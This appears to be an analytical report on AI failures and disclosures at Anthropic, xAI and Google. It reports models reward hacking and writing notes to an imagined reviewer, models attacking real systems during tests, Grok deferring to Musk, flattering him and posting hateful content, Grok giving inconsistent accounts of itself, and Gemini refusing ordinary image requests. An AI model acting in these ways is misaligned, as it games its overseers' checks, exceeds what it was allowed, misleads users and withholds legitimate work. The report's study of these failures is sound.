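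Anthropic's tests had in fact shown that lowering the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium would make the model perform slightly worse and respond much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made the change because high effort had sometimes kept users waiting so long that the screen appeared frozen. It misjudged how much users would mind the worse performance. They reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and most stayed on medium even after Anthropic had made the choice easier to see. The small average decline might also have hidden larger ones on difficult tasks, where long reasoning presumably helps most, but the company published no breakdown.

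The bug came from an attempt to make resuming a session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which saves work on the next request, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, Anthropic would have to process the conversation again, so its engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of text to process.

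Instead, the code repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it lost even the reasoning behind the current step. The repeated deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

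This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a version built for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The tests missed the bug partly because Anthropic considered idle sessions unusual. It called them a "corner case", but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

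The length limit was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it had selected. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the limit.

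Anthropic did not name that evaluation, explain whether 3% meant percentage points, or say how many other evaluations it had run. The number of evaluations matters because a company that runs enough of them will see some decline by chance. If it runs 20, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If it counts only evaluations on which two models both decline, that chance falls to about 5%, assuming the two models' results are independent. They are not entirely independent when both models attempt the same tasks. The 3% figure is therefore decent evidence that the length limit did some harm, but a poor measure of the harm in daily use.

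Anthropic reported no dangerous answers or lapses in its safeguards during the period when Claude Code wrote worse code and lost the context of its work. But safety instructions and filters in the runtime layer can fail in the same ways. If a context bug deleted a safety summary about a suicidal user, the model's test scores would probably not change, since the developer may run those tests without the product's surrounding code. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's system prompt.

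### The audit of Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's next figures came from an earlier stage, training. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the code that scores the attempt. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

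Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It describes how the company's checks on training environments fell behind. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, after the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to resolve each automated warning.

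In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, asked the staff responsible for each environment to test and repair it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged "over 10% of environments in our production mix" for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, had sections on evaluating environments and monitoring training data, so Anthropic had made this practice public before August.

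The 10% is the share of environments that were flawed, and their share of training could have been quite different. If models trained in each flawed environment three times as often as in each sound one, the flawed tenth would account for 25% of the training. If they trained there a third as often, it would account for less than 4%. Anthropic did not report how heavily it used the flagged environments, or how many of them rewarded cheating rather than being merely broken. The figure may also be too low, because some flaws escaped detection. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer.

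Anthropic had also accidentally exposed some of its models' reasoning to its scoring system, another fault that helped to prompt the freeze. It tries not to score the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites Anthropic's April estimate that about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought were exposed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes an August estimate of 5.1% for the same model. The later figure is a percentage of training episodes, and counts only those in which the exposed reasoning went on to influence training. Anthropic may have revised its estimate downwards, or it may have measured two different things.

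The environment audit measured how common the defects were, but not how they had affected the models. Anthropic hypothesized that flawed environments had contributed to the summer's break-ins. In support, it trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to reward hacking, and in simulations this model attacked other systems in pursuit of its task. Anthropic's released models did not do so to the same degree. The experiment makes the hypothesis more plausible, but training on 80 environments picked for their flaws exposes a model to flaws much more heavily than training on a mixture in which most environments are sound.

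In a later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic looked for the source of one fault it had identified, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real. It found no single root cause in training. The behaviour appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding it. This finding does not show whether the environments encouraged the other fault, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

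### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of the company's own models, disclosed a safety lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should block the models from helping with chemical and biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

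As in the Claude Code episode, the model was working as intended and the fault was in a setting. Anthropic had meant the setting only for internal use, but it switched off both the blocking on this traffic and the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review, so that review could not reveal the gap. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

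To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's limits, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

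The random sample gives only moderate reassurance about the transcripts that staff did not read. If one in ten of the exercise transcripts had been worrying, a sample of 30 would have missed them all about 4% of the time. The number of dangerous conversations that the search failed to flag is a more serious uncertainty. To estimate it, Anthropic would have needed to read a sample of the unflagged conversations, and The Next Web mentions no such check. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But having found this gap, it now thinks it more likely that its safeguards have others.

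### Which figures outsiders can test

Outsiders can roughly repeat some of this work. Anthropic published the wording of the length limit, so anyone who pays for access to its models could run a public programming benchmark with and without that line. This would not reproduce Anthropic's own test, which used the rest of Claude Code's prompt and an unnamed evaluation, but a large effect in the opposite direction would be hard to reconcile with the postmortem. Anyone who still has access to successive GPT-5 models could put the same questions to each, with and without a playful system prompt, and count the mentions of goblins in the answers.

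Readers cannot inspect the goblin reward, the training environments or the contractors' conversations, so they depend on the company to count correctly, and even an honest count can be wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three break-ins after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, and widened the search to about 481 million. This correction and the one to its February risk rating were both unfavourable to Anthropic. They give readers some reason to believe that the company will publish bad news about itself, and also to treat its first figures as provisional.

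Companies also choose which faults to measure in public. OpenAI could trace the goblins in detail with little risk to its reputation, since it could call them "harmless, even charming". It published no such comparison of scores for the user-feedback reward it suspected in the GPT-4o case, where the fault had encouraged people's delusions. Anthropic's Risk Report contains far more embarrassing material but, as thezvi argued, how reassuring it is depends on whether it discloses most of the failures or only a small part of them. Some evidence on this comes from one of Anthropic's own models, which the company gave access to internal documents and asked to review a draft of the report. According to The Next Web, the model objected in the published review that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

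In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI policy, judged the risk reports valuable for transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Access to unpublished material can partly make up for that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had such access when it reviewed the February risk report's section on the dangers of AI that automates research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. This finding does not imply that the risk was high.

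## Published instructions: Grok's system prompts and what they did not show

Outsiders can read a system prompt, but not a reward signal or a private audit. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, blamed faulty instructions for three of Grok's public failures in 2025. It began posting its prompts online after the second. Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, xAI's social network, where users summon it by writing @grok in a post. Its replies on X are public, and users spotted the February and May failures before xAI mentioned either.

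### February: a line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within about a week, users who asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and to show its reasoning, found a reference to an instruction that they had not expected. As Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, it told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

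Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Fortune (2025), he added that Musk had played no part, that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". At the time, xAI let Grok repeat its prompts to anyone who asked, which Babuschkin presented as a deliberate policy of openness, but the company did not yet publish them.

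The openness worked in that users found the line and the company withdrew it. It is less clear how the line got in. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes Babuschkin wishing that the employee had asked for confirmation first, and a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could really change the prompt without review. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that a review took place before a larger update and missed the change. These accounts suggest different problems, since either xAI had no review and needed to create one, or its reviewers overlooked a sentence about the company's own founder.

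The employee may also have been following the company's example. Two days earlier, xAI had patched Grok to stop it from answering that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025).

Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might be steering Grok by other means, such as further training. An ordinary model update or different search results could also have unintentionally changed the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about these other controls.

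### May: "white genocide" and the move to GitHub

On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

xAI explained two days later that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised in response:

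- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review;
- to set up a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Readers most wanted to know who was responsible and how the change had worked. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* pointed out that xAI's statement disclosed neither. xAI put the restored prompt on GitHub, so the repository started with no record of the incident.

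The restored prompt told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, and warned against automatic deference to mainstream authorities or the media. On 15 May, Grok had answered a question about the Holocaust by doubting the figure of six million Jewish victims, which it associated with "mainstream sources". The Decoder suspected that this was a side effect of the unauthorised change. The published prompt revealed another possible cause, since the authorised instructions also encouraged distrust of mainstream sources. xAI published no test that would distinguish between the two explanations.

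xAI was not the first large developer to publish its prompts. Anthropic's archive of them goes back to July 2024, ten months before xAI's repository, according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Anthropic's archive had gaps too. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison had to rely on a leak for the instructions that govern Claude's tools, because Anthropic had left them out. But xAI did offer a convenience that Anthropic did not. GitHub keeps every version of a file and shows which lines changed and when, whereas Willison had to have a program assemble a comparable history from Anthropic's release notes.

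### What the change history let outsiders check

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", without explaining how. At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the published prompts. One instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well.

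Journalists could therefore report the exact wording of an editorial decision within a day, without a leak or help from xAI, which did not answer The Verge's request for comment. They could also track how the wording changed. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the May prompt had only warned Grok against deferring to the media, while the July prompt told it to presume bias. Hansen dated the change to Monday, a day later than The Verge did. Both dates could be right, because the time on GitHub shows when xAI published a line, not when Grok began to receive it.

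A dated history of the prompts also makes experiments possible. The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's API, using xAI's prompts from different dates. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, Grok under the 16 May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

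FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reproduces a passage from the Times article on how xAI's updates up to 11 July had changed Grok's answers. The answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly about government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion. That means at least 21 of the 41 answers moved right, about 14 moved left and at most half a dozen did not move. If xAI wanted to move Grok to the right, its instructions did so imprecisely. Some of the movement may also have been chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

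The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the political slant. But the Times could re-create only the prompts that xAI published. If Grok on X was receiving other text, the Times tested a slightly different product from the one the public used.

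### July: instructions that were not in the file

According to xAI, Grok was receiving text other than its published system prompts on 8 July. That day it posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. xAI disabled its replies that evening and apologised on the night of 11 July, Pacific time.

xAI traced the trouble to an update to the code that feeds the @grok bot. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and reintroduced "deprecated" (retired) instructions, which Grok received for 16 hours. The table lists these events alongside the changes that outsiders could see.

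| Eastern time, July 2025 | Event | Visible on GitHub? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok | No change reported that day |
| Between Friday 4 and Sunday 6 | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood executives | No change reported before these posts |
| Sunday 6, 7:01 pm | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| Tuesday 8, about 2 am | The code update brings back retired instructions | No |
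| Tuesday 8, about 6 pm | The 16 hours end | No |

The GitHub file is limited as evidence mainly because it has no entry for the code update. In its apology, xAI quoted three of the retired instructions, including one that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that sentence in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. Someone who had checked the repository on the morning of 8 July would have seen the line about politically incorrect claims and reasonably blamed that.

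The published file could differ from what Grok received for two reasons. First, xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand and could forget to do so, so Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Second, the files on GitHub are templates, written in a format called Jinja, with gaps for a program to fill. When a user tags Grok, code chooses a template, fills it and can add further instructions, which even an up-to-date template would not show. To see everything, an outsider would need the finished text that the model received for a particular post.

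xAI promised to publish the bot's new prompt, and it announced that it had removed the retired code and "refactored the entire system", which means reorganising the code. It did not promise to publish any of that code.

### How well xAI's July explanation holds up

xAI's explanation was more exact than the one it had given in May. It gave a time, a duration and the wording of the harmful lines, and the times fit what others recorded. Sixteen hours from 11 pm Pacific time ends at 6 pm Eastern the next day, and Czopek notes that at about 6 pm Grok's account was already disowning its earlier posts.

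The company also reported "multiple ablations and experiments", which probably meant deleting one instruction at a time and rerunning Grok on posts that had drawn hateful replies. Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's findings in full. Besides the line about causing offence, xAI blamed the instruction "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response", and another to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

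This is a plausible mechanism, and it resembles the "match the user's vibe" line that OpenAI later cleared of blame in the GPT-4o episode. xAI claimed to have tested the suspected lines but published no results. It did not disclose how many posts it used, how often Grok's replies were hateful with all three lines in place, how far that rate fell when it deleted each line, or whether any single line was enough to cause the behaviour. Deleting lines one at a time can mislead because, if either of two lines is enough on its own, deleting just one changes nothing and both seem harmless.

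The historian Angus Johnston called the explanation "easily falsified". TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes his objection that in one of the most widely shared examples Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, in a thread where nobody had posted anything bigoted and several users argued with it to no effect. This is a strong reply to Musk's claim on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, and it also counts against xAI's description of Grok as "susceptible to existing X user posts". It is weaker against the rest of xAI's statement, because a model instructed to be engaging and unafraid of causing offence might well produce something offensive even in a polite conversation.

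CBS News reported another pattern that mirroring alone does not explain well. Several users told Grok that it had misidentified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", a name that seems to have come from a troll account. Grok acknowledged the error but went on making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had only been mirroring the thread, the corrections should have steered it away from those comments. But the posts that xAI's code retrieved for Grok may still have included the troll's material.

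The dates are a harder problem for xAI's explanation. Over the preceding weekend, Grok had answered a question about bias in Hollywood by pointing to Jewish executives and the supposedly progressive themes of their films. That was before the "politically incorrect" line appeared on GitHub and at least a day before the code update, so neither could have caused it. The cause must have been something else, perhaps an unpublished part of the improvement that Musk announced on Friday, or a tendency the model already had. xAI may well have been right about the posts of 8 July, but its explanation does not cover these earlier, milder ones, which also alarmed people.

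xAI also stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model". In a narrow sense this is probably true, since changing the code would not alter the model. But an instruction not to fear offending people does not mention Jews or Hitler, so Grok's training must have supplied that content or at least failed to rule it out.

Musk's complaint of 12 July about "garbage" at the foundation-model level suggests that the fault lay in the model. In the same post, which Maginative (2025) reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and he promised that the company's next model, V7, would be much better. This and xAI's account, in which deleting a few lines was enough, may both be true, because Musk wanted to stop both the Nazi material and answers he considered too left-wing. He complained that it was surprisingly hard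 to avoid both. Deleting three lines could have ended the praise of Hitler and still left him dissatisfied with the rest. An outside expert whom Value the Markets quoted in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* also expected a proper repair to require retraining the model, and called prompt edits and filters "Band-Aids".

xAI left another matter unexplained. If it had once used these instructions and then retired them, they presumably did not cause an outbreak of this kind the first time. The model may have changed since then, or the old lines may have reacted badly with the new permission to be politically incorrect. xAI did remove that permission from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, so it seems to have had some suspicion of it. Within days, though, a stricter version was back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"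 for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes it as requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

Reporters disagreed about whether the line was still in Grok's prompts, even though they could read the repository. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it there in mid-July, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have deleted it. The repository had a separate file for each version of Grok, so the reporters may have read different files.

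### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a contentious subject, it often looked up Musk's first. Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and allowed it one word. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted in its visible reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". According to Ars Technica's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*, another user watched it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". TechCrunch's *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions* reproduced the searches for Musk several times.

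Nothing in the published prompt, which instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties, called for this. After 8 July, the absence of such an instruction from the file was weaker evidence that xAI had not given one, since retired lines could reach the model without appearing there.

Other observations suggested that the published prompt had not left out an order to follow Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best kind of mango, and that asking "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support" produced a longer answer with arguments for each side. A hidden order to follow Musk on politics would probably have applied to both wordings. Willison thought it more likely that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, inferred that it should give Musk's because xAI had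 built it and Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the company wrote, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI also reported a fault with Grok's surname. Since it had none, it searched the web for one and found the week-old jokes about "MechaHitler".

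Willison (2025) matched this statement to the changes on GitHub. xAI had added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In another, it told Grok that on questions about Grok's identity "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and it later tightened this instruction to apply "even when asked". The repository worked in this case as xAI had promised in May, because readers could compare the company's announcement with its changes.

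The most informative part of Grok's published prompt may have been a developer's comment that The Decoder found on 13 July. In it, the developer conceded that deferring to Musk was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This suggests that the problem lay in the model and that the new prompt lines were a temporary remedy. xAI had not published a system card for Grok 4 at that point, so the comment was one of the few official hints about the model's training.

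### Why Grok's statements about itself are weak evidence

Much of what people believed about these incidents came from asking Grok. A model can copy out its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes, and Grok did so correctly in February. But a model can also invent a convincing prompt in the same style, and a reader can't tell which it is. The model has even less information about its training or the code around it, because neither is in the text it receives.

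In May Grok gave contradictory answers. It told some users that its prompt required it to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real", even when the question was about something else. When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it said no. The first answer fits the behaviour much better and may be close to the truth, but xAI never confirmed the wording. In February, by contrast, Babuschkin confirmed the chatbot's claim, which made it solid evidence.

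Grok's explanations of its July posts were even less consistent:

- It attributed them to "Elon’s recent tweaks", which had "dialed down the woke filters", as CGMagazine's *Grok’s Offensive Outburst Sparks Outrage as xAI Attempts Quiet Cleanup* reported.
- It described "MechaHitler" as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).
- On the evening of 8 July it blamed "an earlier model iteration", as Czopek noted, although xAI later placed the fault outside the model.
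- After xAI's apology it blamed deprecated code, as Engadget found.

The last of these matches xAI's account, and Grok very likely got it from there. Because Grok can search the web and X, it can find a rumour about itself and repeat it as if it had inside knowledge, as it did with its surname. Agreement between Grok and the news therefore doesn't confirm either.

In July, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, for its system prompt. It said it could not share the prompt and, when asked, confirmed that its instructions forbade this. The refusal suggested that xAI was retreating from its policy of leaving its prompts open, but another user showed that the display might be failing to render certain formatting marks in the prompt. Willison added that when Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 version through a search. He concluded that nobody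 outside xAI could tell what was happening.

Journalists have nonetheless treated Grok's answers as statements from xAI, and xAI has made the mistake easier. It posted its July apology on Grok's account, so TechCrunch had to explain that the text appeared to come from the company and not the chatbot. Reports also conflict over who explained Grok's Holocaust answer in May. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reported that xAI had attributed the answer to the unauthorised change. The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified the matter, and headlines from The Guardian and TechCrunch credited the "programming error" explanation to Grok. If those three outlets are right, *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* presented a chatbot's guess about its own fault as the company's finding.

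### The repository after the summer of 2025

xAI went on updating the repository for a while, but irregularly. xAI's GitHub page, in a copy from the autumn of 2025, gives 2 September as the date of the last change. In early January 2026 a reporter found that Grok's published safety rules were about two months old. By late May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, dated the last change to six months before, which would be around the end of November.

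The SourcePulse page is not strong evidence, since its description still calls the repository "actively updated", but other evidence is consistent with its date. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI. At about the same time, *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from commercial chatbots, included instructions for Grok 4.2. If SourcePulse's date is correct, xAI had not changed the repository for months by then, and anyone looking for the newer model's instructions had to rely on extracted prompts, which may be inaccurate.

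The repository may never have covered every version of Grok. SourcePulse lists prompts for the chat assistant, the bot on X and two search and explanation features. In 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that xAI's website was revealing instructions for chat characters, including a therapist, a romantic companion and a "crazy conspiracist" told to keep people engaged with follow-up questions. This lapse made the instructions widely known.

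Later incidents brought fewer explanations. In November 2025, a few days after xAI updated Grok to version 4.1, the chatbot began to rate Musk as fitter than LeBron James and more intelligent than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked it. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* objected that many of the questions were straightforward. xAI deleted posts and answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

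A change to the prompt may have been more informative than that reply. Particle's *Grok's founder-flattering answers lead to deletions and system-prompt change*, a news summary, reports that xAI edited the GitHub file to stop Grok from using older posts by Musk, xAI or itself as context. That would suggest the praise came partly from what Grok was reading, and not only from users trying to manipulate it. But the edit closely resembles the line xAI had added in July, so the summary may have mistaken an old instruction for a new one. The date does fit SourcePulse's estimate of the last change, though.

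The most serious later incident began in late December 2025, when Grok complied with large numbers of requests on X to undress or sexualise pictures of real people. AI Forensics, a French non-profit, estimated that 2% of the images Grok generated showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Lawfare. Grok posted an apology at a user's request, as Ars Technica explained in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026). Many outlets reported this as an apology from Grok and said that xAI was fixing its safeguards. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, quoted another post from Grok's account that dismissed the complaints as being about "just pixels". X's safety team gave the first official response, blaming the users and threatening to suspend them. The response mentioned no changes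 to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

The company was silent about its safeguards, so the published rules became the best source on them. Belanger found in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* that the rules gave top priority to refusing requests that showed clear intent to exploit children sexually. They also told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to infer from words such as "teenage" or "girl" that a person was underage. Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products, told her that requiring clear intent does little in practice, because users can hide their intent and even an innocent request can produce an unacceptable image. He recommended checking the finished images as well as the requests.

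Outsiders could not have made this criticism so precisely without the file on GitHub. But Georges acknowledged that he did not know how xAI checked Grok's output. The rules showed what xAI had told Grok to refuse, but not whether any filter inspected the images before Grok posted them.

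## Inference from outputs: Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's chatbot drew Black and Asian Nazis. Without a published prompt, people who wondered why relied on the pictures, their captions and a short explanation from Google. Many concluded that a hidden step was adding words to their requests, though Google's explanation did not mention one.

### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024, and complaints began within about a week. On 9 February a Reddit user posted Gemini's response to a request for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman. The user complained that Gemini had drawn an Indian woman with dyed hair, while OpenAI's DALL·E had drawn a white woman from the same prompt. According to Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*, the subject spread widely on X ten days later, when someone posted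 Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women. Most of the pictures showed women of colour, and the post received 4.1 million views.

Requests for historical people had stranger results. Asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers, Gemini produced images of a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. It also gave users an image of a female pope. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced a result for "a 1943 German Soldier" and described the Nazis in such images as multiracial.

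Gemini produced no picture for some ordinary requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that Gemini would draw a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. Gemini also refused when Engadget asked it to make its pictures of popes historically accurate.

On Wednesday 21 February, Jack Krawczyk, a senior product manager for Gemini, acknowledged the historical errors and promised to "further tune" the feature. He added that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests. The next morning, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Raghavan's explanation followed on Friday.

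The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in a memo to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) first reported the memo, and The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024) printed it. Pichai was also responding to complaints about Gemini's text, such as an answer that declined to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm (Michigan Public, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*).

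Nobody outside Google knows how often the image generator went wrong. People tend to post the strangest pictures they get, so the viral ones make failures look more common than they were. *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) reports that shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for six ordinary subjects, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people. The sample is small, and Google may already have begun to adjust the feature, but the results rule out the simplest theory, that Gemini could not draw white people.

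### What "tuned" could mean

The tuning that Raghavan described was also meant to prevent violent pictures and depictions of real people. He described the whole feature as tuned, including the chatbot and the Imagen 2 image model, and did not say that Google had retrained Imagen 2.

Reporters gave different accounts of what Google had left unexplained. McKay, in *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, wrote that Google had fine-tuned Imagen 2. Michigan Public also changed Google's word "tuned" to "fine-tuned". The Financial Times, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pauses AI Image-generation of People After Diversity Backlash*, had already described Gemini as trained to introduce diversity. But Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* attributed the problem to the chatbot, which reworked each request before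 passing it to Imagen 2. The news report carried by WSVN, *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, fairly called Google's post a "partial explanation".

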